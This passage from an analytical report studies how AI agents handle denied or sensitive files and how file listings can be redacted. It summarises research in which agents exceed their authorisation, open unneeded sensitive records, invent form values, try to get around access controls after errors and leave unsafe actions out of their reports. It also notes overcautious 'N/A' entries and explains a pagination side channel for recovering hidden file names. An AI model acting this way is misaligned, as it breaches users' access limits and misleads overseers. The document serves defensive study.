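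No access check blocked either file. The password file was outside the task, and the assessment also carried a warning. In the analyst's folder, the file server would refuse a request for the downsizing plan, so the same behaviour would produce an error message instead of a disclosure. The danger is greater for files that a company labels "Highly confidential" but leaves open to the agent's account, because the company may be relying on the label to keep the agent out.

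### Do warnings and rules help?

Zhang and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that confidentiality markers make leakage worse. They compared 44 cases in which the sensitive text itself carried a marker with the other 1,138. When asked afterwards, five agents disclosed more in the marked cases, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and three disclosed less. The two groups contained different tasks, and with only 44 marked cases, a single case changes the rate by 2.3 points. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that the comparison doesn't show that the markers caused the difference. An agent also sees a marker inside the text only after opening the file, so the marker can't prevent the read.

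Agents also break access rules when every warning is left out. For *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) built an imaginary company in which no file name, folder path or contact record showed who was allowed to see what. In one case, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, and the agent shares it along with the other two. Across five models, the agents broke the company's policy in 90% to 98% of the risky cases.

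That is unsurprising, because the agents had no way to know the policy, and their instructions were to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt, violations fell from 95% to 41%, even though the agents still couldn't see which files the rules covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had the lowest rate, 25%, while GPT-5.4 nano still broke the policy in 85% of cases. The tests mainly covered sharing, sending and deleting, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would read a file it doesn't need.

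Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. When Zhang and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to consider whether information was private before answering, unneeded reads fell from 29% to 23% of cases. A longer instruction that gave the agent a privacy-aware role and listed the kinds of data to protect, such as health and financial records, reduced them to 17%.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personal details that agents disclosed in their tool calls. With no visible rule, agents leaked a protected detail in 67% of sessions. The rate was 60% under a rule to minimise what they shared, 47% under a rule prohibiting particular fields, and 27% under a rule ranking the purposes for which they could use the data. Each figure comes from only 30 sessions, and the models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from leaking in every session to leaking in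 none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had responded well to rules in Wu and Gong's test, leaked as often under the strictest rule as it did with no rule.

The clearest comparison is in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested programming agents on the same harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. The study counted reads of sensitive locations as well as unauthorised changes and deletions. Claude Code never exceeded its authorisation when given the statement, but did so at a rate of 17.1% without it. The researchers treat the perfect result as a warning about test design, because users rarely state their limits so clearly.

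The software around the model also mattered. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

A specific rule can reveal a secret file name. An instruction such as "Do not open Downsizing plan Leeds Q3.docx" puts the title into the agent's context, even if the company has removed it from the listing. The company could instead tell the agent which ten files to use, which is just as specific and reveals nothing about the other two.

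### When a permitted summary lacks a needed field

In Qu and colleagues' tests, an agent could always finish its task without exceeding its authority. It is harder for an agent to stay within its limits if the permitted material doesn't contain something the task requires. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, studied this with agents that filled in web forms to apply for a job, return a purchase, book a trip or register for medical treatment. More sensitive records, such as an order history or medical notes, remained within the agent's reach. The researchers compared five conditions:

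1. The agent received the ordinary documents, including the sensitive ones, but no summary.
2. It also received a summary written for the task, which lacked one field that the form required.
3. It received the same summary with the missing field added.
4. It received the incomplete summary and non-binding advice that this should normally be enough.
5. It received the incomplete summary and an explicit list of the sources it could use and the fields it could submit.

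The researchers call the last condition "Access Restriction", but the restriction was only an instruction. The sensitive records were still open to the agent.

In most of the tests, the form also included text that encouraged disclosure, such as a suggestion that a relative's contact details might help if plans changed. These suggestions led several models to submit much more private information, even when the agent had all the ordinary documents and no field was missing.

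A missing field often led agents to open a larger share of the sensitive sources. In the purchase-return task, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 12% of them when the summary lacked a field and 2% when it was complete. GPT-5.4 Mini opened 46% when a field was missing and 22% when none was. In the medical task, GPT-5.4 opened 58% with an incomplete summary and 17% with a complete one. But in the purchase-return task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened at least 74% of the sensitive sources whether or not anything was missing.

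The other two tasks went differently. The job application lacked the applicant's e-mail address, and three of the six models made one up in every run. They disclosed nothing private, but every application failed. Cheong and colleagues suggest that agents invent a value when its format is easy to guess and search for it when it is something like an order number. In the travel booking, several models opened more sensitive records when the summary was complete. With nothing left to look for, they seem to have focused more on the form's suggestions.

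The researchers call the missing field the main cause of unauthorised disclosure. Their results support this for the purchase return and the medical form, but much less for the job application and the travel booking.

The analyst's agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the quarterly budget template requires the October headcount for Leeds, and only the downsizing plan contains that number. If the agent can't open the plan, it may search other documents for the figure or invent one. An invented figure keeps the plan secret but puts a false number into the budget, and the analyst may not notice.

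Cheong and colleagues also measured how often agents completed the task without disclosing anything they shouldn't. With the incomplete summary alone, they did so in 10.3% of runs. Non-binding advice raised this to 20.8%, and the explicit restriction to 23.3%. The stricter wording therefore gained only 2.5 points over the advice, while the share of tasks completed at all fell from 38.3% to 29.8%. (The paper gives two figures for task completion with neither instruction, 41.1% and 52.8%, so the full cost of the instructions is unclear.)

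The averages combine very different results across tasks. In the purchase return, the explicit restriction raised the share of runs that succeeded without improper disclosure from 22% to 57%. In the travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 became so cautious that they filled required fields with entries such as "N/A", and the bookings failed. In the medical task, the restriction eliminated improper disclosure in the submitted forms, but the agents still opened many of the sensitive records.

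The restriction thus controlled what agents submitted better than what they read. The researchers' own remedy also controls what agents submit. Just before the agent submits a form, a second model compares each field with the summary and clears any optional field that the summary doesn't support. This reduced the average score for disclosing the user's private information from 32.4 to 1.2, on a scale from 0 to 100, without lowering the task completion rate. Like any check on outgoing messages, it could keep a secret from a supplier but not from the analyst.

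### After an error

If the analyst's agent tries to open the downsizing plan, it gets an error. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to ordinary errors with no attacker involved, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a web page that returns 404. Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. These actions included searching unrelated files, contacting outsiders without permission and trying to get around access controls. The agents left about half of the unsafe behaviours out of their final reports.

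The errors seem to have caused the unsafe actions. In 406 successful, error-free runs of the same kinds of task, the researchers found one action of medium severity and none of high severity. Agents typically took two to three times as many steps when they met an error, and the runs with unsafe actions were the longest. Giving the model more time to think didn't reduce the problem. Some kinds of unsafe behaviour, including searches outside the task, were more common in larger and newer OpenAI models.

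The 65% does not estimate how often an office agent would misbehave after a refusal. More than half of the error runs with GPT-5, the main model, involved a missing web page, and some of the agents had full access to the computer's files and commands. The user had also asked for the unavailable item itself, so the error blocked the whole task, whereas the analyst's agent could still summarise the ten files it can read. Language models did most of the grading, although experts agreed with their labels for the type of behaviour 96.5% of the time.

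Still, a refusal protects only the file it covers. An agent that can't open the downsizing plan may respond by searching the calendar, the budget sheet and the lease memo, which it is allowed to read, and could learn of the closure from them.

### Would hiding the names help?

If the company left out the plan's name or replaced it with a placeholder, the agent would have less reason to request the file and so would get fewer errors. But if the budget template still requires the number of staff in Leeds, the agent may search for it anyway.

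Hiding names and labels could do harm if agents can still open the files. A label such as "Highly confidential, HR only" gives an agent some reason to leave a file alone, and replacing it with "File 11" removes that reason. Wu and Gong's imaginary company is in a similar situation, so it should block a file before hiding its name.

None of these six studies tests hiding names directly. A direct test would give agents the same task and folder with the denied names visible, replaced or missing. It would count how often agents tried to open the denied files, searched elsewhere and completed the task. If agents made unneeded reads in 48% of runs with visible names and 36% with hidden names, about 260 runs of each version would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same experiment could compare a bare error with a refusal that includes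 an instruction to stop and ask the user.

The studies also don't measure how accurately an agent can guess a file's content from its title alone. The nearest evidence is the 13% of PrivacyPeek cases in which agents gave a protected fact without having retrieved it. But the follow-up questions sometimes suggested the answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether the trial participant had wanted to withdraw, an agent could have been right by saying yes. A better test would show a model only the title, ask open questions about the file, and subtract the score of a model that hadn't seen the title. Without such a test, figures such as the 6.3 bits for the Leeds title rest on assumed probabilities, and a real model might infer more or less.

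## How can a listing be redacted, and what does each method still reveal?

The company has to decide what the listing should show in place of the two denied files. It could leave them out, replace their names, state only how many there are, or show something false instead. These forms of redaction reveal different amounts, and some make the agent's work worse. To compare them, it helps to know what a listing that revealed nothing would look like.

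### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines the strictest standard, noninterference. It requires that nothing one group of users does with a given set of commands affects what another group sees.

Their definition compares two histories. In one, an accountant saves the budget sheet, HR creates the downsizing plan and renames it, and then the analyst's agent lists the folder. In the other, HR's commands are missing and the rest run as before. HR doesn't interfere with the analyst if the agent receives the same output in both histories, for every possible sequence of commands.

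In one of their examples, a single file doesn't exist at the start. If other people's commands on the file don't interfere with a user, the system will always tell that user that the file doesn't exist, even after someone has created it. By this standard, a system that hides the downsizing plan has to reply as if nobody had written it.

*Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) expresses a similar idea, that each user of a shared computer should see only what a private machine could have shown them. The analyst's private machine would hold only the ten permitted files.

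Goguen and Meseguer exclude the inference problem, so an agent that works out the closure from permitted documents doesn't violate noninterference. The standard also needs an exception for deliberate sharing, because the listing should change if HR gives the analyst access to the plan. The framework allows this through policies for releasing secret data.

### Testing with two copies of a folder

Nobody can try every possible sequence of commands, but a company can look for failures. It makes two copies of the folder with the same ten permitted files. One copy also contains the downsizing plan and the board minutes, and the other doesn't. A tester then makes the same calls to both copies from the agent's account and compares the complete replies:

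- The same ten names should appear in the same order.
- Any totals should match, including the number of items, the size of the folder and the free storage space.
- Each page should end with the same file.
- If the tester saves a new file in each copy, its identifier shouldn't show how many files came before it.
- A request for the plan should produce the same error code, text and headers.
- The replies should take about the same time, averaged over many requests.

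Any difference is a leak, apart from things that vary anyway, such as the time of day. The folder's "last modified" date is easy to miss. If it changes when HR edits the plan, the agent can see that somebody has been working on something in the folder.

A second pair of copies should have the same number of denied files in each, but with different names, sizes and dates, to show whether the replies reveal anything about the files besides their existence. A third pair could have no denied files in one copy and a thousand in the other, which would magnify small differences in response time.

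The tester should save, rename and delete files as well as read them, because a name collision can reveal a hidden file. The test must also cover every route to the folder, including search, the website and the API. Zhou and Zhang argue that a restriction must mean the same thing across such interfaces, and that an evaluation should examine which unauthorised effects remain possible as well as what an agent did. The two-copy test doesn't need an agent, because it compares what any agent would receive.

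Simpler checks can miss a leak. Sebastian (2024), in *Enable Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources for specific Virtual virtual repository*, explains how to turn on JFrog's "not found" setting for a single repository. To verify it, an administrator uses an account with minimal permissions to request a file and looks for a 404. This confirms that the setting is on. To check whether the reply hides the file's existence, the administrator would also have to request a file that doesn't exist and compare the two replies in full.

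A clean result doesn't prove that nothing leaks, since a difference might appear only after a call the test doesn't include. But the test is easy enough to run after every software update.

### The order of the steps

A listing is most likely to pass if the server builds it from the permitted files alone:

1. Resolve the path, which means working out which folder the request really refers to.
2. Check which items in that folder the principal may see.
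3. Remove the others.
4. Sort or rank what remains.
5. Count it.
6. Split it into pages.
7. Return the page that the agent asked for.

After the third step, the server no longer works with the denied files, so they can't affect the order, the total or the page breaks.

The server has to resolve a path before it checks permission, because a path can lead to a different file than its name suggests. A shortcut called "Budget notes" might lead to the downsizing plan, and if the server checked only the shortcut's name, the agent could open the plan.

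Resolving a path can also reveal whether a hidden folder exists. In many systems, ".." in a path means "go up one level", so "HR/Leeds closure/../../Finance" leads to the Finance folder. If the server steps through each folder without checking permission, the request succeeds when "HR/Leeds closure" exists and fails when it doesn't. An agent that is allowed to open Finance could use this to test for folders in HR.

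If the server counts the items before removing the denied ones, the agent sees "12 items" above ten names. Sorting all twelve names alphabetically and splitting them into pages before removing the denied ones can reveal more. An agent that asks for one item per page then gets ten pages with a name and two empty ones. If the empty fifth page comes between "Contractor rates" and "Energy costs", the hidden file's name must fall between those two in the alphabet.

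If the agent may also save files in the folder, it can recover the whole name. It saves a file called "Dm" and checks whether that file appears before or after the empty page. If "Dm" appears first, the hidden name comes later in the alphabet. The agent then renames its file and tries again, halving the remaining possibilities each time. Each character could be one of 26 letters, ten digits, a space or the end of the name, so six attempts are enough to identify it. "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3" has 24 characters, so 144 attempts would reveal all of it, and a language model could probably guess the rest after "Downsizing pl".

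If the agent can sort the list by date or size, it can use the position of the empty page to estimate the hidden files' dates or sizes too. The marker an agent sends back to request the next page may also leak a hidden file's name, if it contains the name of the last file the server examined.

As in search, the safe order requires a permission check on every file to produce a correct total, which could be slow in a folder of 100,000 files.

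### Six ways to list the downsizing plan

How much a redacted entry reveals depends on what else could explain it. As before, the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a site will close, and the plan exists only if one will. The board minutes are always in the folder, and at most one other file is withheld. If no closure is coming, there is a 50% chance that the folder contains some other withheld file and a 20% chance that this file is an HR planning document. (These figures are invented for the example.)

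A second entry reading "Withheld item" then raises the chance of a closure to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50), or about 18%. If the entry instead reads "HR planning document", the chance rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%.

| What the agent sees | Chance that a site will close | What else it reveals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3.docx", which it can't open | 100% | The site and the quarter | The title gives away the main news |
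| "HR planning document" | 36% | The department | Somebody has to choose safe labels |
| "Withheld item" | 18% | That a file exists | The agent can't tell whether the file matters |
| "2 hidden items" below the list | 18% | The number of hidden files | There is no entry to ask about |
| No entry | 10% | Nothing | The list looks complete |
| "Car park survey.docx", a false entry | 10%, if the analyst believes it | More, if the analyst is suspicious | The agent may repeat the falsehood |

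A placeholder reveals least where withheld files are common. An agent learns very little from one more placeholder in a folder that always contains several confidential HR documents, but it learns more from the first placeholder in a folder that has never had one. The timing can also be informative, because an agent that lists the folder every day could notice that a second placeholder appeared on 13 May, the day before the board meeting.

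The company can leak less by replacing the exact count with a less precise message, such as "Some items are hidden." The board minutes are always withheld, so this message would appear whether or not there was a plan, and the chance of a closure would stay at 10%.

A placeholder that keeps its alphabetical position reveals roughly how the hidden name begins, so it should go at the end of the list. The date, owner and size must also be removed from labels and placeholders, or the agent can make inferences from them as it would for a named file.

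If the agent needs an identifier for each placeholder, the server should generate it at random. A hash of the file's name, which is a code computed from the name, can reveal the name because the same text always produces the same code. An agent that knows the method could compute the codes for the 160 most likely names and see which one matches.

### Two records under one name

A cover story is a false entry that protects a secret. Military databases use cover stories because a gap can attract attention. The third volume of *NCSC Technical Report 005* (Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Flight 007, whose cargo of alien spacecraft debris is top secret. The ground staff are cleared to know the flight's route but not its cargo. They learn the cargo's size and weight, and may even watch the loading, so a blank cargo field would make them curious. The database therefore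 lists the cargo as debris from a weather balloon.

To do this, the database has to hold two records for the same flight. Staff with top-secret clearance see the real cargo, while everyone else sees the weather balloon. Storing several records under one name, at different levels of secrecy, is called polyinstantiation.

Polyinstantiation also deals with the name collisions that make omission difficult. Sandhu and Jajodia, in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, describe a table of starships that contains one secret record, for the Enterprise. A user without clearance, who sees an empty table, tries to add a ship with the same name. Every response open to the database at that point has a serious drawback:

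- If it rejects the name, the user learns that a secret record exists.
- If it replaces the secret record, it destroys valuable data.
- If it keeps both records, users with clearance see two ships called Enterprise.
- If it forbids all new entries once the table contains a secret one, which one project proposed, nobody can add any ship at all.

Sandhu and Jajodia conclude that the problem has to be prevented before anyone tries to add the duplicate. One of their solutions is to divide the names in advance, so that ships with names beginning with A to E are unclassified and those with names beginning with F to T are secret. The company could reserve names beginning with "HR-" in the same way. The server would then reject any such name from the agent, whether or not a file with that name existed.

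With polyinstantiation, the server would instead let the analyst's agent save its own "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3.docx" and show the agent only that version. The HR director would see two files with the same name and could send the wrong one to the board. Blaustein and colleagues warn of similar confusion in databases, where sometimes no single record correctly describes the real object.

Cover stories also need maintenance. In another of Sandhu and Jajodia's examples, a user without clearance changes the Enterprise's stated objective from exploration to mining. The objective in the secret record also changes if it refers to the public one, but remains exploration if it is a separate copy. The people who wrote the cover story have to choose which behavior they want and then check that the two versions remain plausible together.

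An agent makes cover stories riskier because it may reuse whatever it reads. If the folder contains a false car park survey, the agent could mention it in a summary or add money for resurfacing to a budget, whose readers would have no reason to doubt the figure. The analyst will eventually hear about the closure and may then wonder which other files were invented.

A false entry doesn't meet the strict standard if HR creates it only when there is something to hide. The folder then contains a car park survey only when there is a plan, so the two copies differ. An analyst who knows what the survey means can infer that the plan exists.

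Sandhu and Jajodia's *Eliminating Polyinstantiation Securely* (1992) describes an alternative that doesn't give users false information. The database displays the word "restricted" in place of the Enterprise's destination and doesn't let ordinary users change it. These users can infer that the real destination is secret. Sandhu and Jajodia accept this disclosure because a trusted person decides when to make it, so a malicious program can't trigger it merely by altering data.

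### Refusing or lying

The same choice arises when an agent asks a direct question. A database can protect a secret by refusing to answer or by giving a false answer, and *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2001) compares the two methods.

*Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) illustrates refusal and lying with a patient, Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The person querying the database knows that a broken arm means a low workload and a broken leg means high costs, and is allowed to learn either consequence but not both. The database truthfully confirms the broken arm. When the person then asks about the leg, a true answer would reveal the forbidden combination, so the database either refuses to answer or falsely says that the leg isn't broken.

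Under Biskup's refusal rule, a system checks both possible answers and refuses if either would reveal a secret. The refusal itself therefore reveals nothing, as with a simulatable auditor.

A system that lies has to keep its answers consistent, which can force it to hide more than the company intended. Suppose the company is willing to admit that one of the eight sites will close, but not which one. A system that refuses can confirm that a site will close, then decline to answer about each one. A system that lies can't confirm this, because answering "no" for Leeds and for the seven other sites would contradict it. It has to deny from the start that any site will close.

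Biskup also describes a combined method, in which the database gives a false answer when the true one would reveal a secret, and refuses to answer when the false one would too. He states that all three methods protect secrets against someone who asks any sequence of questions, because the answers always fit some possible state of the world in which a given secret is false.

The protection holds even if the user knows the method. In their work on refusal, Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows both the policy and the algorithm that enforces it. This is a demanding assumption, but an agent may well have read the product's documentation.

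It also weakens the case for lying. If a system always answers "no" when asked whether Leeds will close, a user who knows the rule learns nothing from the answer, just as with a refusal. An agent that doesn't know the rule will believe the answer and may act on it. In a company, where colleagues and their agents depend on each other's information, refusing seems clearly better.

### Should the agent know that something is missing?

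Leaving an entry out reveals the least, but the agent then sees a list that looks complete. If someone asks whether the company has any plans for Leeds, the agent may say that no such document exists. It might write a new analysis of the site's costs when HR already has a better one. It also won't suggest asking for access, because nothing in the list shows that a restricted document exists.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether models notice such gaps. It has 72 tasks about company purchases, audits and security incidents, and in 58 of them the agent isn't allowed to see important evidence. In one task, the visible documents suggest that a purchase should go ahead with caution, while a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that should stop it.

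A scripted program that answered from the visible documents and never mentioned a gap presented incomplete answers as complete in all 58 tasks, as expected from its design. Of the five real models, Claude Haiku made this mistake in 29% of the 21 incomplete tasks about company purchases, GPT-4o made it in 5%, and the other three never did. None of the five made it in the audit tasks. Only the three Claude models attempted the security incident tasks. They also avoided the mistake, but Haiku sometimes refused to answer when a partial answer would have been acceptable.

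These rates probably understate the danger of omission. In the purchase example, one visible document mentions that restricted material is missing, so a model can detect the omission. A folder that simply omits the downsizing plan provides no such clue. The benchmark is also small and uses invented documents, and Tallam describes the results for real models as preliminary.

Tallam recommends that agents report what is missing, which part of the organisation holds it and which conclusions it affects. That would help someone deciding on a purchase. But in the example, the ideal report names the missing item as a liability annex, so an agent must disclose that the annex exists to get full marks. In a similar report, the analyst's agent would say that it lacked a downsizing plan held by HR.

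Software can also go wrong when a denial is unclear. GitLab's *Archive endpoint returns 302→200 sign-in page for private repos instead of 401/403*, a bug report, describes failures that began around 1 April 2026. The program involved was npm, which installs packages of JavaScript code. When npm tried to download a private project from GitLab without logging in, GitLab redirected it to the sign-in page and returned that page with code 200, which means success. The failure unfolded in three steps:

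1. npm saw the success code and treated the sign-in page as the package.
2. It tried to unpack the page and stopped with an error about an unrecognised archive format.
3. Because it thought the download had worked, it never tried its other method, which was to copy the project with the version-control program Git.

Installations that had worked on 31 March now failed, and the error message did not show that the real problem was access. GitLab's API returned a 404 for the same kind of request, which npm could have recognised as a failure and which would still have hidden whether the project existed. The problem was that the denial looked like a success, and a silently shortened list has the same fault. An agent's download tool could similarly save a sign-in page under the name of a report, and the agent might then tell its user that it had the report.

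Another argument for placeholders is that a denial can lead to a request for access. In *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, a browsing agent sees an X over the parts of a page it may not use, and an agent using an API receives an error describing what it was denied. In one mode, the agent then asks the user for the missing permission.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) shows that such requests don't require names. The paper's agents can list protected records by identifier, category and owner without seeing the content, then use the identifiers to ask permission to share particular records. A similar tool for reading files would let the analyst's agent ask about "item 7f3" without seeing the title.

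The argument for omission is that even an anonymous placeholder can reveal some secrets. Blaustein and colleagues make this point with the blank cargo field, and He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, account for it in their design for agents with long-term memory. The system records internally whether it has withheld evidence, but its answer must not reveal protected metadata. They tested the design on 24 hand-written cases rather than with real language models. Supporters of omission can also argue that HR already knows who needs the plan and can tell them directly.

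A fixed notice addresses much of the objection to omission. The company could put the same message on every listing, whether or not anything is missing: "This list shows only items you may open, and there may be others. Ask the records office if you need something that isn't here." The two copies of the folder would still look the same, but the agent would know whom to ask and would know not to claim that a document doesn't exist. However, the notice can't show which answers are incomplete, and readers will soon skip it if an agent repeats it in every summary.

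For most office files, showing the name is the best choice. Titles such as "Travel budget 2026" reveal little and help people find what they need. Generic labels, such as "Medical report" in a personnel file, work when the type of document isn't secret but the title might be. Someone has to choose categories broad enough to be safe.

Placeholders suit collections where withheld items are routine, such as legal case files, and a missing item could change a decision. A bare count is enough when a person only needs to know that the list is incomplete and can ask a colleague about the rest. A cover story is hard to justify outside military or intelligence work, where an opponent may be watching for gaps and the organisation can maintain the false version.

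Omission is the right method when a file's existence is secret, and it should come with a fixed notice and a rule for name collisions. A company can also use different methods in the same folder. For example, the listing could show "Board minutes 14 May.docx", since everyone knows the board met, and omit the downsizing plan. The analyst's agent could then ask for access to the minutes.

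## What do current products show an agent about denied items?

Vendors differ on whether to show an agent the names of files it may not use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions about a company's e-mails, meetings and documents, often shows the name with a link. Docker's agent software leaves the name out. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which help people write programs, fall somewhere in between.

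### Files the user may open and files the user may not

Microsoft 365 Copilot works with its user's permissions. Microsoft explains in a training page from June 2026 that Copilot can reach the e-mails, chats and documents the user has permission to access. If HR keeps the downsizing plan on a site the analyst can't enter, Copilot should therefore give the analyst neither the plan's content nor its title.

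The rules are more complicated if the analyst can enter the site but a sensitivity label protects the file. A label can encrypt a file and specify what each group of people may do with it. Two of these usage rights matter here. VIEW lets someone read the file, and EXTRACT lets them copy text from it. The analyst could be in one of three positions:

- **Neither right:** Copilot can't summarise the file for the analyst.
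- **VIEW only:** Copilot won't summarise the file but can give the analyst a link to it.
- **VIEW and EXTRACT:** Copilot can summarise the file and use its text in other answers.

In the first position, it isn't clear whether the title can still appear. Microsoft gives the example of a file encrypted for certain teams and says that people outside those teams can't get a summary, but it doesn't mention the title. Encryption covers the content, but the search index can still read the metadata, so the title might appear in an answer. A company can check by searching for such a file from an account with the analyst's permissions.

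### Why Copilot can link to a file it won't summarise

A summary copies information from a file into a chat, where the file's restrictions no longer apply, whereas a link takes the user back to the file, where the program that opens it can still enforce them. Microsoft therefore uses the EXTRACT right to determine whether Copilot can display text from an encrypted file, according to its April 2026 documentation.

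Copilot can summarise an encrypted file for anyone who has the EXTRACT right to it. When an administrator sets up an encrypting label, the default permission level is "Editor", which includes EXTRACT. An e-mail marked "Encrypt-Only" also grants the right, but one marked "Do Not Forward" does not. The person who encrypts a file always has the right, so the HR director could get a summary of a plan she had encrypted.

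If she saves that summary as a new document, Copilot normally gives it the plan's label. If Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the destination is read-only, it doesn't add the text. This reduces the risk that a summary in a team folder will reveal a protected file. But in June 2026, label inheritance worked only in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Also, a label on a whole site doesn't pass to the files inside it.

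A company can also use a data loss prevention policy, a rule that stops software from sending sensitive data to the wrong place. If the policy identifies a labelled file, Copilot treats it like a file with VIEW only, whether or not it is encrypted. Copilot doesn't summarise the file but can provide a link to it.

Double Key Encryption is stricter. It requires a key that the customer holds and Microsoft's services can't use. Microsoft says that Copilot doesn't return items encrypted this way, and that it stops working in an Office program while one is open. Leaving these items out of results is redaction by omission, while the link is closer to an ordinary visible name.

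### A search for "downsizing plan"

In Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* (late 2024), Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, tested a label setting that stops Microsoft's services from analysing a document's text. Copilot still listed several protected documents on a sensitive topic and reported that they were protected. Redmond had assumed that the setting would make documents invisible to Copilot. They didn't appear at first because he had created them recently and one of the indexes that Copilot searches hadn't processed them yet.

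In one of his examples, Copilot could find documents by the words "downsizing plan" in their titles, although the label stopped it from using their text.

Redmond could open all of the listed documents, so Copilot revealed nothing he couldn't have found himself. The test shows how a title can reach someone who has access to a document but has never noticed it, but it doesn't show that Copilot would reveal the Leeds title to an analyst with no access to the file. Many people in a large company may be able to open files that nobody meant to share with them, and a question such as "What are we planning for Leeds?" could bring one to their attention.

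Because the index updates with a delay, a company that repeats the test by creating a few trial files and searching for them the same afternoon could find nothing and wrongly conclude that the label hides them.

When Redmond asked for the main points of a protected document, Copilot still wrote an answer, which it introduced as "a general overview" and based on the model's own knowledge and a web search. None of the main strategies it described were in the document. If Copilot did the same with the downsizing plan, a reader who missed the introduction might mistake general advice about redundancies for the company's decision on Leeds.

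The word "protected" doesn't tell the user much either. Copilot also applied it to unlabeled files, because a policy against downloading from their site, or a rule against access from unmanaged devices, had removed the right to extract text. A vague message discloses less, but the user can't tell from it whether to ask for a different label, change computers or give up.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that it would extend the label setting to every connected feature that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Redmond wrote in June 2026, in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services*, that people could still find files with this label because the index includes them. The setting also disables some checks that warn people before they send sensitive data, because those checks need to read the text.

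### Should protected titles stay searchable?

Redmond gives two reasons for keeping metadata in the index. If labels hid it, people couldn't search for protected documents they are allowed to open, and Microsoft's eDiscovery tools, which lawyers use to find evidence, wouldn't work.

The first reason is convincing for most files, since someone who needs a protected contract should be able to find it by name. The second reason explains why an index must exist, but not why every employee's assistant should search it. A company could let its lawyers search all titles but hide a few sensitive ones from everyone else.

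Microsoft offers two broader controls for SharePoint, its system for storing shared documents. One, Restricted SharePoint Search, which it announced in March 2024, limits search to an approved list of 100 sites. Redmond points out in Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* (2024) that this restricts people as well as Copilot. In a company with 2,000 sites, nobody could search the other 1,900. Microsoft presented the feature as a way to gain time while a company reviews its permissions, and it suits that purpose better than permanent use.

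Restricted Content Discovery instead uses a list of sites to block. It was still only planned when Redmond ran his tests. By June 2026 he described it as blocking AI access to entire sites, and he recommended keeping critical information on blocked sites. This looks like the better control for the downsizing plan. HR could add its planning site to the list, and Copilot should then stop finding the plan's title, even for people allowed to open the plan. Redmond recommends the feature for this purpose but doesn't report testing it.

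Sensitive files aren't always on one site, though. If someone copies the plan to a project site that isn't on the list, only the label protects it there, and the label doesn't hide the title. Redmond also advises people to leave revealing words out of titles and subjects. For files that a small group shares in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, he suggests a private channel, whose files people outside the group can't open.

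### Meetings, channels and other exceptions

A meeting invitation can have a sensitivity label too. According to Microsoft's April documentation, the label applies to the body of the invitation but not to the date, time or recipients. Copilot's answer to "What meetings do I have on Monday?" doesn't have the label, but its answer to a question about the agenda does.

For the Leeds closure, the revealing details are the date and recipients, which show that HR and the legal department meet the Leeds manager every week. A summary based only on those details would presumably inherit no label, so a control that relies on labels wouldn't stop the agent from sending it on.

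Channel Agent, an assistant for shared Teams channels, creates a more direct problem. It answers questions from the channel's files, messages and meetings, and it checks the EXTRACT right only for the person who asks, but everyone in the channel can read the reply. If the HR director asked about the downsizing plan in a channel that included the analyst, the reply could summarise a file the analyst can't open. Microsoft warns the person who asks that this can happen, and administrators can turn the feature off. A data loss prevention policy can't stop Channel Agent from summarising labelled files.

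Microsoft also documents two cases in which Copilot can use encrypted text without EXTRACT. In one, someone encrypted the file separately from its label. In the other, the text is on a page in the active tab of Edge, Microsoft's browser, and the company doesn't use data loss prevention there. A company that relies on withholding EXTRACT should check for both.

### Hiding names from programming agents

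A programming agent often runs on the programmer's own computer with the programmer's permissions. In that case, the programmer can still open a file that the agent is denied. The denied file often holds passwords and has a conventional name such as "secrets.env", which reveals little. But a project folder might also contain a denied file named "leeds_closure_costs.csv", which suggests that something in Leeds may close.

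Docker, a company that makes tools for running software, lets users hide files from an agent with a list called .agentsignore. According to Docker's *Ignoring files*, as it stood in November 2026, the agent's file tools leave the listed files out of directory listings and searches, and refuse to read or change them. The user only has to put the list in the project folder.

Many projects already have a similar list, called .gitignore, of files that the version-control program Git should leave out of the project's history. Docker's agent leaves these files out of listings and searches, but it will still open one if it knows the name. Docker considers this reasonable for automatically generated files, because they are clutter and not secrets. Listing a password file in .gitignore doesn't protect it, however, because password files often have names that an agent can guess.

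Claude Code uses deny rules. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, when a rule blocks reading a file, Claude Code makes a "best-effort attempt" to apply it to all built-in tools that read files, including search tools. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that every rule will work in every tool.

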